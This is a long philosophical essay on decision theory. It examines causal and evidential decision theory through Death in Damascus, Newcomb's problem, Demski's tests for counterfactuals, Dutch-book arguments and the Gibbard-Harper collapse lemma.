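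### An opponent who predicts the move

Now suppose that, the night before, the opponent predicts what the agent will show and then lays his own penny under a cup. If his predictions are always right, the agent still receives 0 for playing and 1/4 for staying out, so it could not tell from its payoffs whether the opponent was peeking or predicting. But the causal graph no longer has an arrow from the agent's penny to the opponent's.

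Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, has this structure. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In the decision problem, the man knows that Death filled in his appointment book weeks ago, based on predictions. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the payoffs are those of the pennies game.

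Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces how the man would deliberate as a causal decision theorist. If he thinks the book lists Damascus, going to Aleppo looks better. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he takes this as evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and staying looks better. He goes back and forth within a single deliberation, as the agent with the pennies did over many rounds. Under plausible assumptions about how he revises his beliefs, he settles on a credence of 1/2 for each city, considers the two options equally good, and picks one.

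Armendt finds the instability interesting but doesn't think it is a problem for CDT. The early advice to flee was right given what the man believed at the time, and it stopped applying when his beliefs changed. But Schwarz says he is not sure what one should do, since whichever city the man decides on, the other would be better.

Suppose the man goes to Aleppo and dies. A causal decision theorist says he would have lived if he had stayed in Damascus, since the book already listed Aleppo. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) quotes the principle behind this answer from Lewis. The agent considers "dependency hypotheses", which specify how the outcome depends on what the agent does, and weights each by its credence in that hypothesis, not by its credence conditional on the act. When the opponent sees the agent's move, the only hypothesis worth considering is that the agent loses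 whatever it shows. The man in Damascus has two hypotheses to consider, that he survives only by fleeing and that he survives only by staying, and he doesn't know which is true. He survives in one of the cities on either hypothesis, so a causal theorist has no grounds for replacing the 1s with 0s.

Yudkowsky and Soares would replace these counterfactuals. In their version, Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. Their functional decision theorist reasons that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000. The causal decision theorist ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay, so he values staying at 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500 and fleeing at 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is also $499,500. If he chooses with those probabilities, he spends $1,000 on a useless journey almost half the time. Yudkowsky and Soares object that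 he knows Death predicts perfectly but still imagines Death failing on this occasion.

The causal theorist can answer that Death's prediction was right and would have been wrong if the man had acted differently, so supposing a different act does not require doubting Death's record. A further example from Yudkowsky and Soares is harder to answer. The man can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. If he lets the coin decide, he has a real 50% chance of surviving. He knows he will certainly die without the coin, but he turns it down because he already values choosing for himself as highly as tossing it.

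### Paying to play against a predictor

Oesterheld and Conitzer design a similar case in which the agent can also decline to play. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. He should therefore expect any box he buys to contain money with probability 0.25, and to lose $0.25 on average by buying it.

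E(U | buy a box) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential decision theorist buys nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that a box contains money unless the seller predicted he would buy it. His credences in those two predictions cannot sum to more than 1, so he must think at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. He expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. If he did this a hundred times, he would lose $25 on average while expecting to gain at least $50. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty and worth less than a dollar.

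This looks much like the pennies agent's mistake, but the earlier remedy isn't available to a causal decision theorist. The seller filled the boxes yesterday, so the theorist's graph has no arrow from the purchase to the contents, and he has already used the counterfactuals that the graph supports. To get a different verdict, he would have to hold fixed the seller's accuracy instead of the contents of the boxes, which he refuses to do in Newcomb's problem. Being hard to predict may not protect him, because Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who is right even slightly more than half the time can make a profit by putting a little more than $2 in the boxes instead of $3.

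Some methods of prediction may also let the act influence the prediction. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a person facing Newcomb's problem cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice may therefore determine whether the opaque box is full, and Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box. If Death compiled his book this way, the man deliberating in Damascus might be the simulation, and his choice would then cause the entry, much as the agent's move causes the opponent's in matching pennies. Neal thinks a predictor could also do fairly well from statistical patterns alone, and that taking both boxes is rational against such a predictor. By the same reasoning, if Death relied on statistics, the man who died in Aleppo would have lived had he stayed in Damascus.

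## Testing a counterfactual against what actually happens

The least controversial test of a counterfactual is that supposing something true should give us what is actually true. We can compare what the man who died in Aleppo believed would happen there with what did happen, though we can't check how he would have fared in Damascus. Demski's 2018 post on matching pennies gives an example from arithmetic. It is hard to say what mathematics would be like if 2 + 2 were 3, but supposing that 2 + 2 is 4 should give us mathematics as we know it.

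### Truth from truth

Demski states the test as an axiom in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He writes C(A|B) for the claim that if B were true, A would be true.

C(A|B) & B → A

In words, if the counterfactual is true and B is true, then A is true. An agent can use this to refute a counterfactual about one of her own acts, because she can make B true by performing the act. For example, she may believe that a bell would ring if she pressed a button. If she presses it and no bell rings, her belief was false.

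Philosophers call this rule modus ponens. On the account that Lewis and Stalnaker developed, a counterfactual is true if its consequent (the "then" part) holds in all the closest possible worlds where its antecedent (the "if" part) holds. The rule follows as long as no world is closer to ours than ours is to itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, most theorists accept the rule for simple counterfactuals but argue about nested ones. Suppose a captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the prisoner dies. It seems true that if the soldier had shot, the prisoner would have died even if the captain hadn't given the order. Since the soldier did shoot, the rule implies that the prisoner would have died even if the captain hadn't given the order. But that seems false, because a loyal soldier would not have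 fired without the order. The counterfactuals in a payoff table aren't nested, so this exception doesn't affect them.

A stronger rule says that a counterfactual with a true antecedent has the same truth value as its consequent. It adds to the weaker rule that C(A|B) is true whenever A and B are both true. Some people find this addition odd, because if a fair coin was flipped and landed heads, it sounds wrong to conclude that if it had been flipped, it would have landed heads. Lewis and Stalnaker thought the conclusion was true but strange to say, while others accept only the weaker rule.

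Demski's axiom does not imply the stronger rule, since it can be used to show that a counterfactual is false but never that one is true. The stronger rule follows if we add conditional excluded middle, the principle that either C(A|B) or C(not-A|B) is true. Suppose A and B are both true. If C(not-A|B) were true, the axiom would imply not-A, which is false, so C(A|B) must be true. Gibbard and Harper reached the stronger rule this way. Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle because it implies that a fair coin nobody tosses either definitely would have landed heads if tossed or definitely would have landed tails. He still accepted the stronger rule, because he held that no other world is as close to ours as ours is.

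But Lewis did not extend the stronger rule to chances. *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) prints a 1982 letter in which Lewis considers a fair coin that is about to be tossed and will land heads. Lewis says that the coin would land heads if tossed, but that its chance of landing heads is still 50%. Rabinowicz thinks decision theory should use "centred" chances, which take account of how things actually turn out. If someone bets on heads and loses, the centred chance that the bet would lose was 1. He expects this to make little difference to practical advice, because in ordinary cases an agent who doesn't know the result has the same expectation on either view.

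The distinction between outcomes and chances matters when we test an expectation. Someone who values a ticket that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads at 50 cents will receive either a dollar or nothing, and neither result shows that she was wrong. We have reason to doubt her estimate only if the results of repeated tosses keep falling on one side of it.

### Corrections that keep working

Demski therefore proposes a stronger test, that nobody should be able to systematically correct a learning agent's counterfactuals. If the agent repeatedly meets similar situations, its predictions for the acts it takes should not keep differing from what it experiences. He admits that the principle is vague. He models it on logical induction, a method of forming beliefs in which programs called traders bet on claims and the market prices serve as the agent's credences. If the prices are good, traders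 have no efficient strategy for making unlimited money. Similarly, no efficient procedure should be able to improve an agent's counterfactual expectations round after round.

Matching pennies shows why the truth-from-truth test isn't enough. The agent that follows the original table passes that test, because the false entries are all about the penny it didn't show. But once its beliefs have settled, it expects 1/2 from the penny it is about to show and always gets 0. Anyone who has watched for a while can therefore change the 1/2 to 0 and be right in every later round.

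The stronger test allows an agent to leave some actions untried. For example, an agent that expects a disaster behind a door may leave the door shut, even though it then has no record that could show that its expectation is wrong.

### The repeated game with $1 and $10

Demski also considers an agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 or nothing. Let P be the agent's credence that it will take only the big box. The agent has two hypotheses about what each act would pay in the current round.

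Under the physical hypothesis, the contents of the big box do not depend on the agent's choice. The agent's credence that the box is full is P, because the predictor is always right.

E(U | do(one box)) = 10P

E(U | do(both boxes)) = 1 + 10P

Under the logical hypothesis, the prediction would match whichever act the agent chose, so the agent would get $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both.

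| Credence P in taking one box | Physical: one box | Physical: both boxes | Logical: one box | Logical: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |
| 1/2 | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| Close to 0 | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |

If the agent can predict its own choice, it learns almost nothing from a round. An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis will normally take both boxes, since that looks better by $1 whatever P is. P is then close to 0, so both hypotheses predict $1, which is what the agent gets. Planning in advance to take one box as an experiment would not help, because P would then be close to 1 and both hypotheses would predict $10.

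Suppose that P is 1/2. Demski imagines that the agent also cares about later rounds, and that the value of experimenting roughly makes up for the dollar it leaves behind by taking one box, so nobody can tell which act it will choose. If the agent takes one box, it gets $10, as the logical hypothesis predicts, while the physical hypothesis gives an expectation of $5. If it takes both boxes, it gets $1, again as the logical hypothesis predicts, and the physical expectation of $6 is also off by $5.

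The agent need not abandon the physical hypothesis after finding $10 in the big box. The $5 was an average over a full box and an empty one. Once the agent has found the $10, the hypothesis implies that taking one box pays $10 and that taking both would have paid $11. The truth-from-truth test requires the agent to accept the $10, but it doesn't test the $11, because the agent did not take both boxes. Later rounds can't refute the $11 either, since each round brings a new prediction and a newly filled box.

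Demski describes the same result in terms of traders. Suppose a trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a claim to the one-box payoff at the market price of $5 and sells a claim to the two-box payoff at $6. Both claims remain in the market after the agent acts, and the physical hypothesis still sets the price of the claim about the act the agent didn't take.

| Act the agent takes | Claim to one-box payoff (price paid: $5) | Claim to two-box payoff (price received: $6) | Trader's total |
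|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Now worth $10, a gain of $5 | Now worth $11, a loss of $5 | $0 |
| Both boxes | Now worth $0, a loss of $5 | Now worth $1, a gain of $5 | $0 |

The trader correctly predicts the payoff of every act the agent takes and still makes no money. This is true for any value of P, because under the physical hypothesis the two-box claim always costs exactly $1 more than the one-box claim. Demski concludes that traders who believe the logical hypothesis do not seem able to profit, but leaves open whether they break even or steadily lose money. They break even when they stake equal amounts on the two claims, as here.

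Matching pennies gives the same result if we settle the bets this way. Suppose a trader sells claims to both pennies' payoffs at 1/2 each. The penny the agent shows pays 0, so the trader gains 1/2 on that claim. The price of the other claim rises to 1, so the trader loses 1/2 on it and breaks even overall. The trader can therefore profit from correcting the price from 1/2 to 0 only if bets about the act not taken are cancelled.

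A causal decision theorist will see nothing wrong with the $11, as long as "perfect" means only that the predictor never actually errs. There was $10 in one box and $1 in the other, and the agent could have picked up both.

### Permissive CDT

Demski calls the view that the agent may keep believing the physical hypothesis "permissive CDT". It is the permissive version of Eisenstat's subjective view of counterfactuals. The agent has counterfactual beliefs that it does not compute from its other beliefs, and it always takes the act with the highest counterfactual expectation. Its counterfactuals must satisfy the truth-from-truth axiom, and any further axioms must still allow two-boxing.

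After the agent takes one box and gets $10, the axiom refutes every counterfactual on which taking one box would have paid some other amount. To conclude that it would have paid $10, the agent must also assume that it would have paid some definite amount. Demski thinks we might want an assumption like this, but he is wary of building in too much ordinary logic, because an agent that already knows what it will do might then be unable to make sense of supposing that it does something else.

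Permissive CDT also does not force the agent to experiment. Some learning methods make an agent try every option from time to time, so an agent with a button that destroyed the world would eventually press it. A Permissive CDT agent experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Demski expects that a proof that such an agent learns well would have to assume that the agent gets good feedback about its payoffs and that no option is a trap. He thinks the proof would probably also have to exclude Newcomb-style problems. In those problems, the payoff of an act may depend on which act the agent takes, and experiments alone cannot distinguish hypotheses of that kind.

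Demski reports that Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's continued belief in the physical hypothesis as perfectly reasonable. An agent that mostly believes this hypothesis takes one box only as an experiment. So its evidence also fits a predictor that rewards experiments with $10 but would leave the big box empty if the agent took one box for any other reason. If the predictor did work that way, the agent could not find out by experimenting.

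Demski agrees that learning would be impossible in that situation, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning method that favors the physical hypothesis forever. If an agent can have either $5 or $10, we want it to find out which is better by trying both. A method that preserves the suspicion that results would differ outside an experiment could prevent the agent from learning even this. I think this criticism of the method is right, but it doesn't show that the suspicion is false in any particular case.

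### Bets that are refunded

One way to change the result is to use conditional bets, which return the stake if the agent does not take the act the bet is about. Suppose the trader makes the same two trades at $5 and $6 as conditional bets. Whichever act the agent takes, the trader gains $5 on the claim about that act and gets a refund on the other, so the trader makes $5 in every round in which P is 1/2. Traders who believe the physical hypothesis lose that money, so the prices should move towards $10 for one box and $1 for both. An agent that chose by those prices would take one box.

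The difficulty is that refunded bets have a well-known price. Let x be the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true, pays nothing if B is true and A is false, and refunds x if B is false.

x = P(A & B) + x × P(not-B)

Solving for x gives P(A & B) / P(B), the standard definition of the conditional probability of A given B, which philosophers call the ratio formula. An agent using ordinary refunded bets therefore ranks acts by conditional expectation, as EDT does. Demski does not want to follow EDT all the way. If an agent can prove that B implies not-A, the ratio formula makes x zero, and he thinks such proofs mislead agents in the troll's bridge example. He would like a conditional bet that still gives refunds but whose price need not change in response to such a proof. This would mean giving up the ratio formula even when P(B) is above zero, which he calls radical.

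This proposal is a conjecture. Demski had not proved that refunds would fix the problem in the full theory, and he describes whether the physical hypothesis survives as something to "verify/explore". He thought somebody might already have worked out a suitable conditional bet for logical induction, but he and two colleagues could not quickly reconstruct it. No proof seems to have appeared since, though forum comments were still linking to his post in January 2026.

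Demski also suggests constraining counterfactuals directly. The constraints would have to make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback, without forcing the two to be equal at every moment.

### The collapse lemma

In the 1970s, Gibbard and Harper proved a result that connects the stronger truth rule to conditional probability. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that decision theorists have not appreciated its importance. The result is about three credences that seem distinct. The table gives their values for an agent that plays the $10 game, accepts the physical hypothesis, and has credence 1/2 that it will take one box.

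| Credence | Value |
|---|---|
| That the big box is full, given that the agent takes both boxes | 0 |
| That the big box would be full if the agent took both boxes | 1/2 |
| That the big box would be full if the agent took both boxes, given that it does take both | 0 |

Two of the values are the same for a reason. Cr is the agent's credence, a is an act, s is a state, and a > s is the counterfactual that s would obtain if a were performed.

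Cr(a > s | a) = Cr((a > s) & a) / Cr(a) = Cr(s & a) / Cr(a) = Cr(s | a)

The outer steps use the ratio formula. The middle step uses the stronger rule, by which a > s and s have the same truth value whenever a is true. The proof also assumes that the agent's credences are coherent and that its credence in the act is above zero. It does not need conditional excluded middle. Fusco also proves a version for Lewis's theory, in which the counterfactuals are about what the chances would be if the agent acted, not what the outcome would be.

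The agent's present credence that the box would be full if it took both boxes is still 1/2. The lemma gives only what that credence would become if the agent learned that it was taking both boxes, so it does not show that counterfactual expectations equal conditional expectations. Demski later added a note to his 2018 post describing the lemma as an argument for EDT similar to his own. But getting from the lemma to EDT also requires the premise that an agent should choose using the credences it would have after learning what it has done.

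Andy Egan argued for this premise in 2007 with a case called Murder Lesion. Mary is considering whether to shoot a dictator and wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A brain lesion that she may have causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. She thinks she probably won't shoot and probably doesn't have the lesion. Suppose a hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Suppose also her credence that she would hit if she shot is 0.9, but would fall to 0.2 if she learned that she was shooting.

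With her present credence, shooting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

With her later credence, shooting is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6

If she follows CDT, she uses her present credence and shoots. Egan thinks this is a mistake, and that she should use the credence she knows she would have if she shot. He also wants to keep CDT's advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The lemma makes it difficult to do both, because an agent that uses its later credences ranks acts exactly as EDT does. In the $10 game, such an agent values one box at $10 and both boxes at $1.

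Causal decision theorists can reply that Egan's premise is the same evidential reasoning they reject in Newcomb's problem. Fusco prefers to deny that agents should always revise their credences in counterfactuals by conditioning on what they learn. She compares counterfactuals with claims about what might be true. If someone who is certain that it isn't raining comes to accept that it might be raining, her credence in rain should rise above zero, but conditioning can never raise a credence from zero. Fusco suggests that counterfactuals about chances have their own rule. An agent who is sure that an act would bring about particular chances, and who performs the act, should adopt those chances as her credences.

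Her reply can lead to wrong expectations in Newcomb's problem. An agent might think the chance of a full box is already either 1 or 0, with a credence of 1/2 in each, and that its choice makes no difference to this. Fusco's rule, in the version she gives for uncertain agents, leaves its credence in a full box at 1/2 after it takes both boxes. It would then expect $6 on average but find $1 every time, even though it knows the predictor is always right. Anyone could correct this expectation systematically. Fusco says she lacks the space for a full defence, and a fuller version of her rule might avoid the problem.

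### Acts the agent never takes

All of these tests require the agent to perform the act, or at least to have some chance of performing it. The truth-from-truth axiom applies only when the antecedent is true. Demski's rule against systematic correction applies only to acts the agent keeps taking as it learns. The proof of the collapse lemma divides by the agent's credence in the act, so it fails if that credence is zero.

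An agent can draw conclusions about an act it did not take if it assumes that something it observed would have been the same had it taken the act. Rabinowicz gives an example in which an agent who bets wins if two coins land the same way. The first coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, and somebody will toss it whether or not the agent bets. The second has a 1/3 chance of heads, and somebody will toss it only if the agent bets. Before either toss, the chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. The agent declines the bet, and the first coin lands heads. Rabinowicz says that the centred chance that the agent would have won is now 1/3, because the first coin would still have landed heads and the second would have had a 1/3 chance of matching it.

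The physical hypothesis gives $11 because the agent sees $10 in the big box and assumes that the money would still have been there if it had taken both boxes. With the coin, causal and functional decision theorists can both accept this assumption, because bets and tosses show no correlation. They dispute it in the Newcomb game, because the contents of the big box have matched the agent's choice in every round.

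Over 100 rounds, an agent that always takes both boxes earns $100, and an agent that always takes one box earns $1,000. If the two-boxer believes the physical hypothesis, it correctly predicts that it will earn $1 per round. If the one-boxer believes the logical hypothesis, it correctly predicts that it will earn $10 per round. Neither agent tests its belief about the act it never takes. Demski points out that causal and evidential agents can also both predict correctly in a problem called XOR blackmail, although they act differently.

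Demski suggests that an artificial agent could get feedback from a human supervisor about acts it did not take. The supervisor might step in only when the agent's counterfactual expectations looked very wrong. But the supervisor could not observe what those acts would have paid either. If the agent took one box and found $10, a supervisor who accepted the physical hypothesis would report that taking both boxes would have paid $11, while one who accepted the logical hypothesis would report $1.

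## Testing a counterfactual with side bets

Experience cannot refute an agent's belief about an act it never takes, but the bets the agent would accept might still show that the belief is flawed. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that are each acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book, and the person who offers them is the bookie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* works through such bets for the rules of probability. The method is indirect because it judges attitudes by their consequences, as *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) explains.

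Demski applies the method to agents whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional ones. He gave a first version of the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and a more careful one in October 2020. He again uses "CDT" in his broad sense, so the argument is meant to apply whatever the counterfactuals are based on.

### Selling a bet and buying it back

Take any act a for which E(U | a) and E(U | do(a)) differ, and suppose the agent's credence that it will do a is above zero. Just before the choice, the bookie offers the agent a bet, B, on the payoff U of the original problem. B pays nothing unless the agent does a. If the agent does a, B pays

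U − E(U | do(a)) when the conditional expectation is the higher of the two

E(U | do(a)) − U when the counterfactual expectation is the higher

If the amount is negative, the agent pays the bookie.

At this stage the agent treats its coming choice like any other uncertain event, so it uses its ordinary credences to value B.

Value of B before the choice = P(a) × |E(U | a) − E(U | do(a))|

This is above zero, so the bookie can choose a lower positive price, 2d. The agent expects to profit at that price, so it buys B.

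While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers to buy B back for d. The agent can now combine each act with either keeping or selling B, and it compares these options by counterfactual expectation. If it does a, the counterfactual expectation of U is E(U | do(a)), so B has an expected value of zero and selling is better by d. If it does any other act, B pays nothing, so selling is again better by d. The agent therefore sells B whichever act it prefers, and recovers only d of the 2d it paid.

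To set up the trades, the bookie needs to know the agent's two expectations and its credence in a, but he does not have to predict the choice. The agent knows all three values too.

Consider a single round of the $1 and $10 Newcomb game with a perfect predictor. The agent accepts the physical hypothesis and has credence 1/2 that it will take one box, so one-boxing has a counterfactual expectation of $5 and a conditional expectation of $10. The bet B pays U − 5 if the agent takes one box. Before the choice, B is worth 1/2 × (10 − 5) = $2.50. The bookie sells B for $1 and offers to buy it back for 50 cents.

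| Option | Counterfactual value when choosing | Final result, after paying $1 for B |
|---|---|---|
| One box, keep B | $5.00 | $14.00 |
| One box, sell B | $5.50 | $9.50 |
| Both boxes, keep B | $6.00 | $0.00 |
| Both boxes, sell B | $6.50 | $0.50 |

The agent takes both boxes, sells B and leaves with 50 cents, when it would have had $1 without the bookie. It would also have lost 50 cents if it had taken one box and sold, leaving with $9.50 instead of $10. The option the agent ranks lowest would have left it with $14, and an evidential agent holding the same bet would choose that option.

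### An agent that sees the buy-back coming

One difficulty with this doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. An agent that knows the bookie's plan knows that it will sell B for 50 cents, so B is worth only 50 cents to the agent, and it won't pay $1 for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer notice the same weakness in a simple scheme of their own, in which a seller lets a buyer undo a purchase for a small fee. A buyer who expects to undo the purchase doesn't make it. They insist that the buyer should know all the rules from the start, which seems right, since a sensible person can lose money to an offer she had no reason to expect.

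Demski's earlier version gets round this by having the bookie make the later offer whether or not the agent accepted the earlier one. In the $10 game, the bookie offers the agent 50 cents during the choice if it agrees to owe him U − 5 should it take one box. The agent will accept even if it holds no bet, because at that moment the debt has a counterfactual value of zero. Before the choice, though, the agent expects to lose $2 on this deal, receiving 50 cents and losing $2.50 on the debt. It can't stop itself from accepting later, but B would cancel the debt exactly. So it buys B for $1, which reduces an expected loss of $2 to a certain loss of 50 cents.

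With this change, the agent knows the bookie's whole plan and still loses, even though refusing both deals would have cost it nothing. It buys B as insurance against a choice that it expects to make but wishes it wouldn't.

### An agent that knows what it will do

The example also assumes that the agent's credence in one-boxing is 1/2. This is odd for a CDT agent, since taking both boxes looks better by $1 whatever the credence is. The agent should be able to work out that it will take both. If p is its credence in taking one box, B is worth p × (10 − 10p) before the choice.

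| Credence p in one-boxing | Counterfactual expectation of one box | Value of B before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| 0.1 | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| 0.01 | $0.10 | about $0.10 |
| 0 | $0 | nothing |

Demski accepts that the bookie has nothing to sell when p is zero. For an act the agent is certain to perform, his argument requires only that the two expectations agree, and a confident two-boxer's do, since both are $1. He also accepts that an agent loses little by keeping a large gap between its two expectations for a very unlikely act. He tried to extend the argument to acts with zero credence by having the bookie pay the agent a little to take on a bet, then charge it to cancel. But if the agent does something else, the bet is void and the agent keeps the bookie's money.

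Demski gives two reasons why this does not settle the matter. First, real agents are rarely certain what they will do, because working out the best act takes time and they may not have finished. Second, a decision theory is supposed to advise agents who do not always follow it. If an agent is unsure whether it will take one box or two, CDT still advises it to sell B. Demski says causal theorists can hardly object to such agents, because their own treatment of the smoking lesion relies on them.

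Neither reply is a serious problem for a causal theorist in Newcomb's problem, who can say that the agent lost money because she misjudged herself. In Death in Damascus, however, causal deliberation itself leads the agent to a credence of 1/2 in each city. If the appointment book is right 99% of the time and survival is worth 100, staying has a counterfactual expectation of 50 and a conditional expectation of 1. A bet that pays 50 − U if she stays is worth 1/2 × 49 = 24.5 to her before the choice and nothing during it. The bookie can sell it to her for 10 before the choice, buy it back for 5 during it, and make 5 wherever she goes. She can't avoid the loss by making up her mind, because as soon as she is confident of staying, fleeing looks better to her.

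### Acts that happen by accident

Designers of learning agents sometimes add a random device that occasionally overrides the agent's choice, so that the agent tries every act. This gives every act a credence above zero. Alex Mennen pointed out in a comment on Demski's argument that credence produced this way does not support a Dutch book.

Suppose the agent always chooses both boxes, but the device makes it take one box in 1% of rounds, and the predictor foresees what the device will do. B now pays U − $0.10 if the agent takes one box, so it is worth about 10 cents. The bookie sells it for 5 cents and buys it back for 2.5 cents. In 99 rounds out of 100, the agent takes both boxes, sells B back and loses 2.5 cents. In the other round, the device steps in, the agent keeps B, and B pays $9.90. The agent makes about 7 cents a round on average, because all of B's value comes from the rounds in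 which the device steps in, and the agent never sells B in those rounds.

Mennen also considers an agent that can decide what to do with B in the event of an accident. He argues that it would keep the bet. The counterfactual expectation of 10 cents is the agent's estimate of what it would get by choosing one box itself, so it doesn't apply when the device makes the choice. Even a causal theorist then expects $10, because the predictor foresaw the device.

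Demski answered that the agent may escape the loss but CDT's advice is still bad, because CDT ranks taking one box and selling B above taking one box and keeping B. This criticism is about the order of two options that CDT tells the agent to avoid, so it is much weaker than showing a sure loss. Mennen is right about accidents, but his objection does not help the woman in Damascus, who is uncertain about her own choice.

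He also comments on timing. The $5 in B's terms comes from a credence of 1/2. If the agent's credence rises to p while it deliberates, B's counterfactual value for one-boxing becomes 10p − 5, and once p is above 0.55, an agent that takes one box would rather keep B than sell it for 50 cents. So the loss is certain only if the agent's credences are the same at the sale and at the buy-back. Demski stipulates this by making the two offers back to back, with no news in between. The stipulation is natural in Damascus because deliberation settles at a credence of 1/2.

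### Whether the bet changes the choice

A bet that pays if an agent takes one box gives it a new reason to take one box. Demski assumes that B doesn't change the agent's credences about its choice, and that the two versions of an act split whatever credence the act had before. Ordinary Dutch books rely on a similar assumption, such as that buying a bet on rain doesn't make rain more likely. The assumption is more doubtful for the agent's own acts, because the agent has a great deal of influence over them and none over the rain.

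Demski's main answer is that the bookie can make the stakes as small as he likes, say a thousandth of their original size, so that they never outweigh the agent's other reasons. This could fail when two acts are exactly tied, because any bet might then decide between them. The two cities in Damascus are tied, but the bet doesn't break the tie, because B has a counterfactual value of zero for either city and the bookie pays 5 for it whichever the agent chooses. Demski admits that this defence is not entirely convincing and that different laws of probability might apply to events an agent can influence. He doesn't know what those laws would be, and no critic in the discussion proposed any.

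### Paying to avoid an offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer derive a sure loss for a causal agent without stipulating the agent's credence in its own act. They start with their offer of two boxes at $1 each, on which a causal buyer loses 25 cents on average. A causal theorist might object that "on average" assumes the evidential way of forming expectations, which is what is in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage to make the loss certain.

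The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will not make the offer if he pays her 20 cents. The buyer knows the rules and cannot commit on Monday to refusing the offer on Tuesday.

| What the buyer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | Loses $0.20 for certain |
| Doesn't pay, then buys a box on Tuesday | Loses $0.25 on average |
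| Doesn't pay, then buys nothing | Loses nothing |

A causal decision theorist knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday. Viewing that purchase as an onlooker would, he expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he accepts the seller's offer to prevent it for 20 cents. An evidential decision theorist who knew that he would switch to causal decision theory overnight would also pay. The problem is therefore Tuesday's purchase. The seller wants him to make that purchase, so she hopes he turns down her Monday offer.

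Knowing what he will do does not help this buyer. If he expects to buy the left-hand box, the right-hand one looks better, and if he expects to buy nothing, both seem full. The seller does not need inside information either, because a third party could predict the buyer's choice and fill the boxes, and the seller would then know no more about their contents than the buyer does.

Most people are predictable, so the buyer probably is too. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. The seller can also arrange to empty both boxes whenever she sees him toss a coin to pick one. Tossing then looks worse to him than buying nothing, so he goes back to choosing for himself.

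The more serious defence is that a rational person may value the same thing differently at different times. Before Newcomb's predictor examines her, a causal decision theorist will pay to commit herself to taking one box, but afterwards she would take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not criticize her for this, since she can no longer influence the prediction. Similarly, when both boxes are transparent, evidential decision theorists will pay to commit to one-boxing before they look, but would take both boxes once they have seen the money.

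Nothing of this sort happens between Monday and Tuesday. The prediction was made by Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing overnight. The only difference is that on Tuesday he is choosing whether to buy. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, blames guaranteed losses of this kind on the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts, from which evidence that any observer can see becomes irrelevant or invisible.

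Demski replies similarly to the objection that his agent sells B because it has learned which act it is taking. The agent is only considering each act in turn and has not learned which one it will take. Even if it had, he says, it would sell B whatever it learned, and an agent that can foresee this should not have paid $1 for the bet.

According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the usual case for taking both boxes rests on the general principle that nobody should knowingly take an option when she can name another that would leave her better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices. Paying the seller on Monday leaves the buyer 20 cents worse off than refusing twice, whatever is in the boxes. A causal theorist who takes both boxes because that is better in every state needs to explain why the same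 reasoning doesn't rule out the payment.

One of several repairs is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then keep his 20 cents, but he would still lose money in the single-stage version, which has no Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that this repair gives odd results. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have chosen on Thursday, she takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, she may have no earlier decision to go back to and may take two boxes.

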